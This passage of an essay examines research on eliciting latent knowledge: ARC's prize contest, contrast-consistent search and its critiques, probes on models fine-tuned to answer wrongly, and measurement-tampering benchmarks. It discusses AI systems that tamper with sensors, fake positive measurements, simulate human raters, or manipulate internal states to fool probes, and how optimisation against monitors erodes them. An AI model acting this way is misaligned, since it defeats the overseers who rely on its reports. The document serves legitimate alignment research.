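Applying this idea to ELK is an after-the-fact interpretation, but it explains how a loosely defined term could be productive. To a theorist at ARC, ELK means finding a training strategy that has no counterexample, while to a machine-learning researcher it means measuring accuracy on a set of models and questions. Both can describe their work as getting a model to report what it knows, and each has a reason to read the other's work.

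In the replies to Burns's post, one reader restated his assumption in terms of ARC's report. If a network represents truth as a simple direction, the reader argued, then answering honestly is much simpler than almost any of the cheating strategies in the report, so the most important question is how simply the network represents truth. Another reader objected that a method built on incidental properties probably wouldn't withstand optimisation, as a solution to ELK must. Because Burns had named ELK and explained where he departed from it, his readers could judge his method against a known set of conditions, and their replies would have been useful to theorists as well as experimenters.

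The museum's director, however, gave collectors standard methods for recording what they had caught, where and when, so specimens from amateurs who collected for pleasure still carried the information zoologists needed. No similar standard requires papers on ELK to state which of ARC's conditions they keep. Burns did so voluntarily in his post, but Park and colleagues did not, so a theorist has to work out from MechELK itself that it needs the correct answer in advance. A shared term can help groups that define it differently cooperate, but only if each result includes enough information for the other group to use it.

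### What the prize contest shows

The largest recruitment figures come from ARC's own contest, which drew 197 proposals. ARC awarded $274,000 in total, giving 32 proposals prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and another 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. In the first round, it evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded eight of them a total of $70,000. If the ratio of proposals to people stayed the same, about 160 people submitted the full set. One participant guessed that at least 100 people, and quite plausibly more than 500, engaged with ELK in some way.

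These people came to work on the strict problem. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC asked for a strategy "for which we can't think of any counterexample", and acknowledged that the situations it had in mind might never come up in practice. To win, entrants had to specify a training strategy that handled the counterexamples ARC had already described. The contest therefore can't show that loosening the problem recruited anyone, and it counts somewhat against the argument because it shows that a worst-case problem can attract many people.

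Money was one reason for that, and the organisers were also looking for people they might hire. But the contest also gave newcomers much of what an experimenter gets from a dataset. The known counterexamples served as a fixed test, and ARC's staff marked the entries. Entrants did not need to know much earlier research or solve the whole problem. They only had to add one good step to a line of argument that was already published. ARC also recommended the exercise as a way to "get into ARC's headspace", and the participant who made the estimate above recalled weekend retreats about ELK and many junior researchers using it to find out whether theoretical work suited them. That participant persuaded a friend to come to Berkeley to work on the problem, and the friend later took a research post at Anthropic.

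However, this feedback took up the time of a very small organisation. ARC did not plan to evaluate proposals that arrived after 15 February 2022, so later newcomers had the list of counterexamples but no one committed to marking their answers. A strict problem can draw people in when experts are available to judge their attempts, but anyone can download a public dataset and score a method on it without those experts. This is probably the best argument that the measurable version helped.

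Some people also found the strict problem remote. Prometheus Science Bowl, a student competition that used ELK as a subject, mentions an "often-voiced complaint" that ELK has little basis in reality, and replies that it is central to alignment. Average-case work answers the complaint more directly because it uses real models that anyone can run. But it is hard to know how many critics later took up average-case work.

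Sam Marks, one of the contest winners, moved from the strict problem to the looser kind of research. He won $20,000 in the first round and later co-wrote a paper with Max Tegmark on how language models represent true and false statements. His path is consistent with the view that average-case work gave people from the contest something to do next. It is equally consistent with the view that he had already joined the field because of the strict problem, and that the measurable version only changed what he worked on.

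### Who took up the empirical version

A better test is whether people say the measurable version brought them in. The clearest statement of this kind comes from Hänni, Laurito and colleagues, four participants in SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. In *Possible ways to expand on "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision"*, they say they chose to extend Burns's paper because they saw "an interesting direction where we could contribute concrete progress towards alignment".

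Their plans show how much work one measurable result can create. One member of the group worked mainly on ideas, two on running code and one on writing. They had begun to reproduce the paper's results with its released code and were also writing their own version. They listed well over a dozen possible follow-up projects, such as trying other prompts, combining several layers of the network, or adding a few labelled examples to see how accuracy changed. They also wanted to test small, medium and large models on tasks where larger models give worse answers, to see whether the internal representation of truth got worse as well.

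One proposal concerned the training objective of CCS, which pushes the probe's probabilities towards 0 or 1. Hänni and colleagues pointed out that real probabilities need not be close to either. They suggested taking two statements, such as *P* = "2 + 2 = 4" and *Q* = "cats are mammals", and requiring the probabilities of the four possible combinations to add up to one:

*p*(*P* and *Q*) + *p*(*P* and not *Q*) + *p*(not *P* and *Q*) + *p*(not *P* and not *Q*) = 1.

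The idea might not have worked, because a probe that gave every combination a probability of 0.25 would satisfy the equation without tracking truth. But a small team could test it with existing code.

The example of Hänni and colleagues is good evidence that measurability attracts effort, but weak evidence that it recruits people to the field. All four had already joined an alignment programme, where their supervisor was the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Without the Burns paper, they would presumably have worked on a different alignment project. Their explanation does not mention ELK or ARC. They call their subject "DLK", after the paper's title, so the result attracted them, and the shared name may have had nothing to do with it.

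Other follow-up work is similarly limited as evidence. Claybrough, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision – extensions and testing*, used a hackathon to try CCS on ambiguous examples as well as clear-cut ones. A task that someone can start at a hackathon is very easy to take up. But Hänni and colleagues thank Jonathan Claybrough for feedback on their own plans, so the two projects were connected and shouldn't count as independent examples of the problem attracting researchers. Students also built a thesis and a course project on the CCS paper. The reviewer who defended average-case ELK thought that Burns and colleagues had introduced many academics to the idea of finding knowledge without labels. That would be a real gain in reach, but the reviewer gave no count.

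EleutherAI, which took the name for its own project, is the strongest case for the name's influence. The group wrote on its project page that the problem seems to capture a core difficulty in alignment. It reported that the performance of CCS could vary greatly between runs, datasets and models, and developed an alternative called VINC-S, starting from another method in the Burns paper. The name clearly helped EleutherAI explain why this work mattered. It is harder to tell whether the name also influenced the decision to do the work, because a group can choose a project and its title for different reasons.

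Funding offers even less support. The clearest sum paid for work under the ELK name is ARC's $274,000, all of which went to the strict problem. Average-case projects also spent money on salaries, stipends and computing time, but their budgets generally don't show whether a funder would have refused the same proposal under a title such as "honesty in language models".

### What would have happened anyway

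Researchers were training probes on neural networks long before December 2021. Burns notes that linear probes were the standard way to evaluate image models trained without labels, and that word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, were well known to contain meaningful directions. Hänni and colleagues mention an earlier paper that used a probe to find the grammatical structure of sentences inside a language model. Once language models could answer factual questions reasonably well, someone was likely to look for truth in their activations, regardless of what ARC called its problem.

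The Burns paper would have made sense without ARC. Its abstract begins with two ordinary problems in training language models: a model trained to imitate people may copy their errors, and one trained to please human raters may produce errors the raters can't detect. Burns and colleagues presented the paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR with keywords that included honesty, truthfulness and interpretability, but not ELK. The title shares the words "latent knowledge" with ARC's report, and Burns discussed ELK in his post for alignment researchers, but the work could still have reached machine-learning researchers under the more familiar headings.

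Some of this research acquired the name "eliciting latent knowledge" only after it had begun, so the name can't have started it. The aim of an early software package for this research was described in nearly the same words as the abstract of Burns and colleagues' paper, but the package's developers wrote "eliciting latent knowledge" where the abstract had "finding latent knowledge", and added the abbreviation ELK.

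ARC's term may still have brought the paper more attention. One alignment researcher later guessed that CCS spread so widely partly because it appeared while ELK was new and exciting. The same person also cited interpretability's standing as arguably the leading direction in alignment research at the time, and the method's appealing mathematical treatment of truth. Either could have drawn readers without ARC's term, and nobody has separated the three effects.

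The measurable task probably did attract effort, since Hänni and colleagues say they chose it because it offered the prospect of concrete progress. That supports loosening the problem more than it supports keeping the name, because the same dataset, baseline and score would have been available under any name. The name itself may have led some people to read ARC's report who would otherwise have studied truthfulness without reading it. Showing a larger effect would require testimony from machine-learning researchers with no earlier connection to alignment that they took up this work because it was called ELK and would otherwise have worked on something else.

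## Whether the shared name made readers overrate an early result

A name that draws attention to a result can also lead readers to give it too much credit. ARC had presented ELK as a problem close to the heart of AI alignment, so people who heard about a new method for it in December 2022 had reason to be excited before reading about the experiments. They could infer progress on the worst case without Burns and colleagues claiming any. The method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), is a good test of whether readers overrated the result, because other researchers later examined it closely enough to show what it could and couldn't do.

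The full argument is a reconstruction, but two older papers describe parts of it. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt complained that researchers overload technical terms. One of their examples is "deconvolution", which in mathematics means reversing an operation called convolution. An early deep-learning paper used the word correctly, but later papers also used it for a common type of network layer that does something else, and readers could no longer be sure which meaning an author intended. The meaning of ELK drifted in much the same way.

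Drew McDermott had made a related complaint in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976). He argued that a programmer who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate, and may fool himself and others. He suggested calling the loop something like G0034 and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it understood anything.

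In the case of CCS, Lipton and Steinhardt's complaint applies to the term "ELK", whose definition experimenters later loosened. McDermott's complaint better fits the word "knowledge", which makes a small classifier sound impressive even to someone who has never heard of ARC. If readers overrated CCS mainly because of the word "knowledge", a stricter use of "ELK" would not have helped much.

### How contrast-consistent search works

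For example, CCS turns the question "Are cats mammals?" into a *contrast pair*, two texts that differ only in the answer: "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researcher runs a language model on both texts and records its activations at one layer. The activations should differ both because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one is true and the other false. To remove the first difference, the researcher takes the activations for each "Yes" text, subtracts the average over all the "Yes" texts, and divides by their standard deviation, then does the same with the "No" texts.

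A linear probe converts each text's adjusted activations into a number between 0 and 1, which is meant to be the probability that the text is true. Call these numbers *p*⁺ for the "Yes" text and *p*⁻ for the "No" text. Training adjusts the probe to make the sum of two penalties as small as possible across all the pairs:

consistency loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]²

confidence loss = [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]²

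The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve that by assigning 0.5 to both statements every time, so the confidence loss penalises any pair in which neither number is close to zero. If *p*⁺ is 0.9 and *p*⁻ is 0.2, the consistency loss is 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.04. If both numbers are 0.5, the losses are 0 and 0.25. To answer the question, CCS averages *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻. The first pair gives 0.85, which counts as a "yes" because it is above 0.5.

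The training never uses the correct answers, which is why the method seemed relevant to questions that people can't answer. But swapping *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ on every pair doesn't change either loss, so training can't distinguish a probe that is always right from one that is always wrong. Burns and colleagues therefore scored each probe both ways on the test set and kept the higher accuracy. A probe that gets 30% of the answers right scores 70% under this method, and no probe can score below 50%. They disclosed this in one sentence. In an appendix, they described how to choose the orientation without labels by using statements joined with "and", but they did not implement the idea. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang later used this kind of logic to make CCS fully unsupervised in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*.

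On average, CCS was about 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly. It also kept working in some cases where the prompt encouraged false answers, which suggested it was finding something other than what the model was about to say. An early critic pointed out that the misleading prompts significantly hurt only one of the six models, so the other five provided little evidence about robustness.

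A four-point gain on questions with known answers is weak evidence that a method would reveal what a superhuman model knows. The reason to expect more was Burns's argument that few features other than truth are logically consistent. If that is right, a method that relies on consistency might work even on questions people can't answer. Most of the criticism over the next year was about Burns's argument.

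### What produced the accuracy

Scott Emmons, an alignment researcher, argued in May 2023 that the contrast pairs produced most of CCS's performance. Burns and colleagues had also tried principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that finds the direction along which data vary most. They applied it to the difference between the two sets of activations in each pair, without requiring consistency. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues credit Emmons with pointing out that this was roughly 97–98% as effective as CCS (*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, 2023).

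That percentage slightly understates how much the consistency loss helped. At an accuracy of about 70%, a shortfall of 2–3% is 1.4 to 2.1 percentage points, or roughly a third to a half of the four-point gain over asking the model directly. But a method that ignores consistency did nearly as well, so the accuracy of CCS was poor evidence that it was guided by the logical structure of truth. Lipton and Steinhardt had criticised researchers for failing to identify what produces their gains, and Steinhardt also co-wrote the CCS paper. Burns and colleagues did publish the numbers that made Emmons's comparison possible.

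*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) tested untrained probes with random weights. On some easy datasets they were 75% accurate on average. This is partly because a probe's answers can be flipped, so a random direction that is right 25% of the time counts as right 75% of the time. Burns replied that CCS was still much better, because going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts the errors from 25% to 5%. He was right, but readers who compared CCS with 50% guessing would have overrated it.

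The trained probes were also not very consistent. On new questions, some CCS probes had a higher loss than a probe that always answered 0.4, which would have a total loss of 0.2 (0.04 for consistency and 0.16 for confidence). These probes often rated both "Yes" and "No" as true, or both as false, but got most answers right because their correct ratings tended to be the more confident ones. A figure in the original paper had made the probes look better. Burns acknowledged that he and his co-authors had forgotten to say that it showed results on the training data.

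Roger then ran CCS repeatedly, each time requiring the new probe's direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. On most datasets, more than 20 such probes had similar accuracy. In UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, removing the first direction lowered CCS's accuracy only from 92% to 91%. These results were a problem for Burns's larger plan, which was to list all of a superhuman model's truth-like features and pick out the right one. The plan assumed that the model would have only a few of these features, such as its own belief and its prediction of what a human would say.

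Burns replied that the 20 probes might sort statements into roughly the same two groups, and so would not be 20 rival versions of the truth. Another of Roger's results is consistent with this. Accuracy fell to about 50% when he removed a single different direction, the difference between the average true statement and the average false one. The 20 probes seem to have shared one signal that CCS had failed to isolate.

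Picking the right feature from the list is a harder problem. Burns suggested using questions too hard for people, on which the "what a human would say" feature should be close to 50/50 while the model's own belief is confident. One reader objected that people can be confident and wrong, especially when they think they have all the relevant facts. The owner of ARC's SmartVault is in this position, because the camera shows a diamond and nothing looks wrong. Burns's test would therefore fail on the example that ARC used to introduce ELK.

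Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann reported in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that CCS sometimes learned features with no correlation to truth, and argued that consistency alone cannot guarantee finding it. Angsten and Hays (2023), in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, noted that the original study had balanced all its training datasets between the possible correct answers, and found that CCS did worse on unbalanced ones. Balancing a dataset is harder without knowing the answers, so this was another way a method "without supervision" had benefited from human knowledge.

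One of Roger's results favored CCS. A single probe trained on several datasets at once did about as well as a separate probe for each, so CCS was not simply finding a different quirk in every dataset.

### A proof that any feature can satisfy the loss

Farquhar and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, wrote the most thorough critique. They proved that the two losses do not restrict which feature a probe detects.

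Consider the question "Are spiders insects?", to which the answer is no, and an irrelevant feature, whether the question begins with the letter A. This one does, so let the probe output *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0. Then

consistency loss = [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0

confidence loss = [min(1, 0)]² = 0.

For a question that begins with any other letter, the probe outputs 0 and 1, and both losses are again zero. The probe therefore gets a perfect score on every question in the dataset, although it detects only the first letter. An accurate probe would output 0 and 1 for the spider question, and its losses would also be zero.

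The same construction works for any feature that divides questions into two groups. To satisfy the losses, a probe has to give opposite answers to the two halves of each pair, but it can label either half true. ARC's direct translator and human simulator pose the same difficulty, since both reporters fit the training data perfectly. A second theorem extends the result to imperfect probes, using a slightly corrected confidence loss. For any probe and any other way of dividing the questions, there is a probe with the same loss that divides them that way.

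These theorems show that bad probes exist but, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, not that a linear probe can express them using a real model's activations or that training will find them. So the researchers ran experiments. In the first, they gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, positive and negative film reviews, and added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50% for every unsupervised method. Of the 50 CCS probes they trained, which differed only in their random starting weights, a substantial number separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

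One reader found this result confusing because both texts in a pair end with the same added word, so a probe that detected "Banana" would output 1 for both and have a high consistency loss. According to the explanation that emerged in the discussion, the probe detects a combination of two words. It outputs 1 when "positive" appears with "Banana" or "negative" appears with "Shed", and 0 otherwise. Every pair then gets one 1 and one 0, and the answer depends only on the added word. This works only if the model represents the combination as its own direction, which language models apparently do.

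Stray words like these are unlikely in a real dataset, so the next experiment added a randomly assigned opinion from a character called Alice. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. The prompt strongly encouraged this by describing Alice as an expert whom everyone copies. Farquhar and colleagues also concede that the probes may have detected only whether the word stating her opinion matched the proposed answer.

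In a subtler version, the task was to identify a text's topic, and the prompt never stated Alice's opinion about that text. It showed her answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes repeated her wrong answer for companies while doing well on other topics. PCA and another standard method were less affected. This is the most worrying of the three experiments, because without the correct answers it would be hard to notice that a probe accurate on most topics was following a character's opinion on one.

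Ordinary changes in wording also affected the probes' accuracy. On a test of common misconceptions, the probes were more accurate when the prompt said to interpret questions literally. Experimenters have no principled way to choose the best prompt unless they can check the results against an answer key.

In a forum post accompanying the paper, Farquhar and colleagues gave a more than 95% chance that CCS would not directly help anyone implement an alignment strategy, and a 70% chance that unsupervised consistency-based methods in general would not. ARC's report had already warned that a bad reporter could learn to look consistent, so they considered such methods unpromising for worst-case ELK, as they would have before CCS. They thought the CCS results did not count as positive evidence for average-case ELK either.

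Their pessimism about future methods depends partly on a prediction that powerful models will represent the beliefs of many other people and groups, because this helps to predict text. Each set of beliefs could be as consistent as the model's own. They tried to show CCS finding the mistaken beliefs of political groups, but got only inconsistent, inaccurate probes. Most of them remained 90–95% confident that CCS can find other people's beliefs. That is high confidence after a failed test, although they had reasons to distrust the test as well as the hypothesis.

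### How highly readers rated it

In a post about the new preprint, one blogger wrote that a solution to ELK "would dwarf all other AI safety accomplishments" to date and come close to solving the whole problem of AI safety. The blogger was excited about CCS because it was a new approach to ELK. This is the most direct evidence that the paper seemed important because ELK did, since the excitement did not depend on any experimental result. It explains why someone would want to read the paper, but doesn't show that they misjudged it afterwards.

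A moderator of the Alignment Forum, where much of the discussion took place, later recalled that people had often called CCS one of the biggest recent advances in aligning systems built with current methods. The moderator knew of dozens of people who had wanted to start research in this direction. By March 2023, Roger thought people had often become "a bit carried away" with the results. A commenter on a later review of the paper said that many people had "dramatically overrated the empirical results".

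This evidence all comes from the impressions of people inside the field. Nobody surveyed readers about what they thought CCS had achieved, so it is unclear how much they overrated it. But they very likely did overrate it, since some of the people who say so also liked the work. Roger considered the research direction interesting and promising, and the commenter praised the ideas in Burns's post.

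### Whether the name was the cause

The commenter attributed the overrating to readers who misunderstood what the experiments had done and why the method worked, and who expected it to work in many cases where it doesn't. The commenter did not blame the name. Other remarks from the time support this. One researcher said that people usually explained CCS by its consistency loss and almost never mentioned the contrast pairs. One reader had to search the appendix and ask a friend for help to understand what it meant to answer each question both "yes" and "no".

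Emmons suggested that coming out soon after ARC's report helped CCS spread, though he says this is speculation. His comment is about how far the paper spread, not whether readers judged it correctly. A larger audience includes more people who will misread a result and more who will check it.

He also pointed to the excitement about interpretability at the time. Someone replied that CCS wasn't really interpretability research, because a probe can be trained to separate true statements from false ones without helping anyone understand the model. If that is right, loose use of the label "interpretability" may also have raised the paper's standing, and it would be hard to tell how much each label contributed.

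Another participant in the discussion agreed that people had dramatically overrated CCS, but no more than other work that "went viral" among alignment researchers. If work unrelated to ELK was equally overrated, the name can't have added much. The person who replied accepted this but argued that the misconceptions about CCS had a much larger lasting impact, probably because the ideas behind it held up. Both claims are also impressions, and neither suggests that the name made readers overrate CCS.

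The experience of the DeepMind group is better evidence. Farquhar and colleagues knew the difference between worst-case and average-case ELK, and nothing suggests that they mistook CCS for a solution to ARC's problem. They were still excited about it, and spent a lot of time trying to build a deception detector with CCS before concluding that it didn't work well enough. They had been too optimistic about the average case, and a clearer label on the paper would not have corrected that.

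The paper itself gave readers some reasons to overrate it. The figure based on training data made the probes look more consistent than they were. The title described the method as working "without supervision", although the scoring used test labels to choose each probe's orientation. It also used the term "latent knowledge", but the experiments had found a direction that separated right answers from wrong ones on familiar datasets. McDermott's remedy would be a title like "Separating contrast pairs without labels", which describes the same experiments and would have excited far fewer people. ARC's report may have made the phrase "latent knowledge" more attractive to alignment researchers, but "knowledge" would have been a strong claim even without the report.

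Burns's post for alignment researchers was much more careful. He wrote that he did not think the paper showed that existing models have beliefs in a very meaningful sense, that anyone could separate a model's beliefs from what a human would say, or that CCS could recover superhuman knowledge or detect a model that was actively lying. He also named ELK and said that he was not taking a worst-case approach. The readers ARC's term was most likely to mislead were therefore the ones most likely to see his warnings, though anyone who read only the paper would have missed them.

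Critics also responded quickly. Robert Huben published reservations in December 2022, the month the preprint appeared, and suggested that a language model's ability to play many roles could give it many truth-like features. Roger's experiments followed in March 2023, Emmons's analysis in May, and the DeepMind paper in December. The connection to ELK probably helped, because readers who took the name seriously enough to go back to ARC's 2021 report would have found a good reason for doubt in its description of reporters that only look consistent.

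The evidence suggests that the shared name did modest harm. It probably brought CCS more readers and raised some people's hopes before they had looked at the results. The appealing but mostly mistaken explanation of why the method worked did more to make people overrate it, because it gave them a reason to expect success on questions no one could check. The correction took about a year, during which some capable people worked on a method they later abandoned, though they might have done so under any name.

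### Unsupervised elicitation since then

The critics did not refute one attractive idea, that a method might draw out what a model can do without relying on human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, including Burns, introduced an algorithm to do this. It was competitive with training on human labels on three tasks, which involved common misconceptions, checking solutions to maths problems and rating how helpful a response is. The researchers also used it to turn Anthropic's Haiku 3.5 base model into a chat assistant that outperformed a similar one trained with human supervision.

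That is a stronger practical result than a four-point gain over asking the model, and it counts against general pessimism about unsupervised methods. It doesn't resolve Farquhar and colleagues' objection, because a method that matches human labels could be drawing out either what the model knows or what it predicts a person would say, and the two are hard to tell apart where people are mostly right. Wen and colleagues describe their method as eliciting "skills", a safer word, because researchers can test a skill by measuring performance without settling what the model believes. In a talk about the DeepMind paper, Varma raised the possibility of using mechanistic interpretability to look for a structural difference between truth and the other features that satisfy consistency.

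Researchers have also continued to study CCS. Schouten and Bloem (2025) rewrote it as an eigenproblem, a standard linear algebra calculation that gives the probe's direction directly, without training from random starting weights. Their version performed about as well as the original. They describe CCS as a way to test whether models represent "binary features, such as sentence truth", which is a fair description because the method can also detect features other than truth, such as the word "Banana".

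The older description is still used alongside theirs. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025) describes its software as a package "to elicit latent knowledge from LLMs". Roger co-wrote the paper, so ignorance of the method's weaknesses can't explain the wording.

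## What average-case experiments show about the worst case

Experiments on existing models can't prove that a method works for every possible model, but they might show how likely the worst cases are. If they do, it matters less that the two problems share a name. Paul Christiano, first author on ARC's 2021 report, believed that experiments could help in this way. He was the reader who replied to Burns's post by restating its main assumption in ARC's terms, and he and Burns disagreed less than their methods suggest.

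### Whether honesty is the simpler thing to learn

A reporter trained on human labels could learn to report the truth, or it could learn to use everything the model knows to work out which answer will minimise the loss, the penalty for disagreeing with the labels. Christiano's core hypothesis was that "report the truth" is simpler than "minimize loss". Gradient descent tends to favour simple solutions, so if he is right, training on easy questions should usually produce an honest reporter.

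This hypothesis is compatible with ARC's counterexamples. ARC had argued that imitating a human may become simpler than telling the truth once the predictor is large enough. ARC's breaker only has to show that this could happen, while an experimenter can study when it happens and whether honesty is still simpler in the models that developers are about to build.

Christiano thought the hypothesis was more likely than not to hold, at least for some time after AI passes human level, and called testing it a key priority for AI alignment. Burns put his own figure at about 75–80% and guessed that Christiano's was about 60%. Most of Burns's figure came from the possibility that developers could make the hypothesis true by prompting or training the model differently.

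Christiano also wrote that the scenario required for a whole set of approaches to fail "just seems kind of crazy". He called the focus on such failures a "subtle methodological decision" and thought it made sense to deal with them if they arose. So Christiano, the person most responsible for the worst-case standard, was not using it to predict that simple methods would fail.

Christiano was less persuaded by Burns's reasons for optimism. He saw no clear reason why a model that understands things people don't would represent ordinary-language claims simply. Burns replied that future models would probably represent truth much as existing ones represent sentiment, and asked what the difference was. One difference is that existing models learn from text by people who understand sentiment. Christiano wanted to know whether the methods would work on a system like a Go-playing network, which never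 trains on true sentences.

Another alignment researcher has suggested two ways that ELK could be solvable in practice even if it is impossible in general. The AI's concepts might stay close enough to human ones that translating between them is manageable, or science might take little enough effort for human understanding to keep up. Each possibility contradicts an assumption ARC's breaker relied on, and experiments could provide evidence about both possibilities.

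### Optimising against a reporter

Even if a simple probe can read the truth from a model today, the probe might stop working once developers rely on it. A commenter on Burns's post raised this objection to his use of incidental properties of deep learning. A property that training produced by accident can disappear if later training rewards the model for losing it.

The commenter described two ways this could happen. First, a developer might train the model against the probe's output, which the commenter considered quite important. If the developer penalises a vault AI whenever the probe detects tampering, the AI can avoid the penalty by leaving the cameras alone or by tampering in a way the probe doesn't detect. Second, the AI might manipulate its own internal states to fool the probe, which the commenter thought less important.

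Searching through many plans creates similar pressure without any further training. Suppose the SmartVault searches a million plans. A thousand of them fake the video perfectly, and only ten honest plans look equally good. A reporter that catches 99% of the fakes and approves every honest plan leaves ten fakes and ten honest plans. If the vault picks one of these at random, it chooses a fake half the time, even though the reporter would look excellent on a random sample of plans. A wider search could find more fakes and make the odds worse.

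Burns agreed that his proposal "wouldn't be robust enough to optimize against as-stated", but this did not bother him much. He thought the easier problem, in which nothing is optimised against the method, captured a large part of the difficulty of the full one. Solving it might still give people something like an aligned superintelligent oracle, a system that answers questions honestly, which they could use to develop more robust methods. He also had ideas for a more robust version of his proposal, but had deliberately spent much less time on them.

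The commenter accepted that a fragile method could still help test other techniques, as long as nobody optimised against it too hard. That seems right, but every flagged plan that people reject adds to the optimisation pressure on the reporter. A developer who uses a fragile probe therefore has to treat an alarm as a reason to stop and investigate, not to look for the next plan that passes.

### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

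Christiano was not surprised that contrast-consistent search could match the accuracy of asking the model directly, because a model about to answer "yes" presumably has a clear internal feature for that answer. His reply indicated that in an informative experiment, the probe would have to do better than the model's own output. Otherwise, its success is little evidence that it tracks truth. The easiest way to test this is to use a model that gives wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly.

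Mallen and Belrose fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets. The resulting 96 models answer correctly when the prompt names "Alice" and wrongly when it names "Bob". In the addition dataset, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 23 + 45 = 68 and accepts 23 + 45 = 78. In another dataset, the task is to decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and Bob only checks whether the second sentence contains a word like "not" or "never".

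The researchers trained probes on prompts with Alice, where the model's answer is correct, and tested them on prompts with Bob, where it is not. A probe that does well in training could therefore be detecting either the correct answer or the model's answer.

The score is the AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true example a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Mallen and Belrose then calculated how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful behaviour each probe recovered:

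share recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the AUROC of a probe that learned Bob's answers from prompts with Bob, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe that learned the correct answers from prompts with Alice.

The best method recovered 89% of the gap. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. For addition, "hard" meant that the smaller of the two numbers was large. Here the best method recovered 75% of the gap. With an average floor of 0.53 and an average ceiling of 0.87, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.79, so the probe would rank a true and a false example the wrong way round about one time in five. Results ranged from 92% on the sentiment dataset to 40% on science questions.

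Much of the remaining error came from how the probe was trained, not from missing knowledge. A probe trained on the correct labels for Bob's prompts reached 0.862, compared with 0.867 on Alice's. The final layer still contained nearly all the information, even though the model's output was wrong.

The layer the probe reads also matters. Probes on middle layers tended to follow the truth, while probes on later layers were less predictable. Mallen and Belrose therefore chose the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well on the training distribution as the best layer's probe. A developer could use this rule in practice because it doesn't require knowing any of the correct answers for Bob.

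These results support Christiano's hypothesis within a limited range. The probes could have learned to predict the model's output, but mostly didn't. However, the fine-tuning changed each model only slightly, and probably added Bob's mistakes on top of knowledge the model already had. A model that learned throughout its training to give answers that mistaken labellers approve of might be organised differently.

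The experiment also doesn't distinguish ARC's direct translator from its human simulator. It rules out a probe that predicts *what the model will say*, but ARC was worried about a reporter that predicts *what a person would say*. If Bob represents the mistaken person, the training labels already exclude a probe that imitates him, because he gets easy questions wrong too. ARC's human simulator is dangerous because it makes no mistakes on the training questions. If the person instead knows as much as the researchers, who know the answers to even the hard sums, a human simulator gives the same answers as a direct translator throughout the test.

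A reverse experiment makes this limitation more worrying. Mallen and Belrose trained probes to predict Bob's answers from prompts with Bob, then applied them to prompts with Alice. These probes didn't follow the model's output either, which suggests that the model still represents Bob's mistaken answer when he is absent. A linear probe can apparently find either the truth or a consistent mistake, depending on its training labels.

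The researchers also tried to detect when the model had stopped tracking the truth, without recovering the truth itself. For each question, they collected the outputs of the probes at every layer into a list of numbers *x*. They used Alice's easy questions to find the average list μ and the usual pattern of variation Σ, then scored new questions by their distance from normal:

distance = √[(*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)].

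This distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95, even though the detector was trained without any examples of Bob's behaviour.

An anomaly detector of this kind avoids the choice between ARC's two reporters, because it only has to detect that the model is working in an unusual way. But a model can work in an unusual way and still be honest. Mallen and Belrose acknowledge that if the detector has been given only easy questions, it may be hard to choose a threshold that lets through honest answers to hard ones. The SmartVault might trigger the same alarm by stopping a thief in a new but legitimate way.

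### Tampering with a diamond detector

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) came closer to the problem that ARC described. It introduced four datasets, built at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, in which several measurements can all indicate success when the real outcome is a failure. One is a version of the SmartVault in code. Each example is a short Python program with a vault that starts out containing a diamond. A protector and a robber take turns to act, and then the program measures the vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond".

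In one example, the protector puts a hard rock in the vault and rewrites the functions that report its shine and description. The robber takes the diamond, but all three measurements still indicate that the diamond is there. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive. In a real positive, the measurements are the same and the diamond is in the vault.

A detection method gets 5,000 trusted examples, in which the measurements always match the truth, and 20,000 untrusted ones. About 2,000 of the untrusted examples are fake positives and 8,000 are real positives, but the method doesn't get the labels that distinguish them. It starts with a model that predicts the measurements and has to turn that model into one that detects whether the diamond is there. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one.

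This test has the structure of ARC's counterexample. A reporter that predicts the measurements fits every trusted example, just as a human simulator fits every training label. On the untrusted examples it gives real and fake positives the same score, so it does no better than 0.5. A direct translator would score close to 1 if the model understood the code. The test can therefore distinguish a reporter that tracks the diamond from one that tracks the sensors, so it is the best match for ARC's problem among these experiments.

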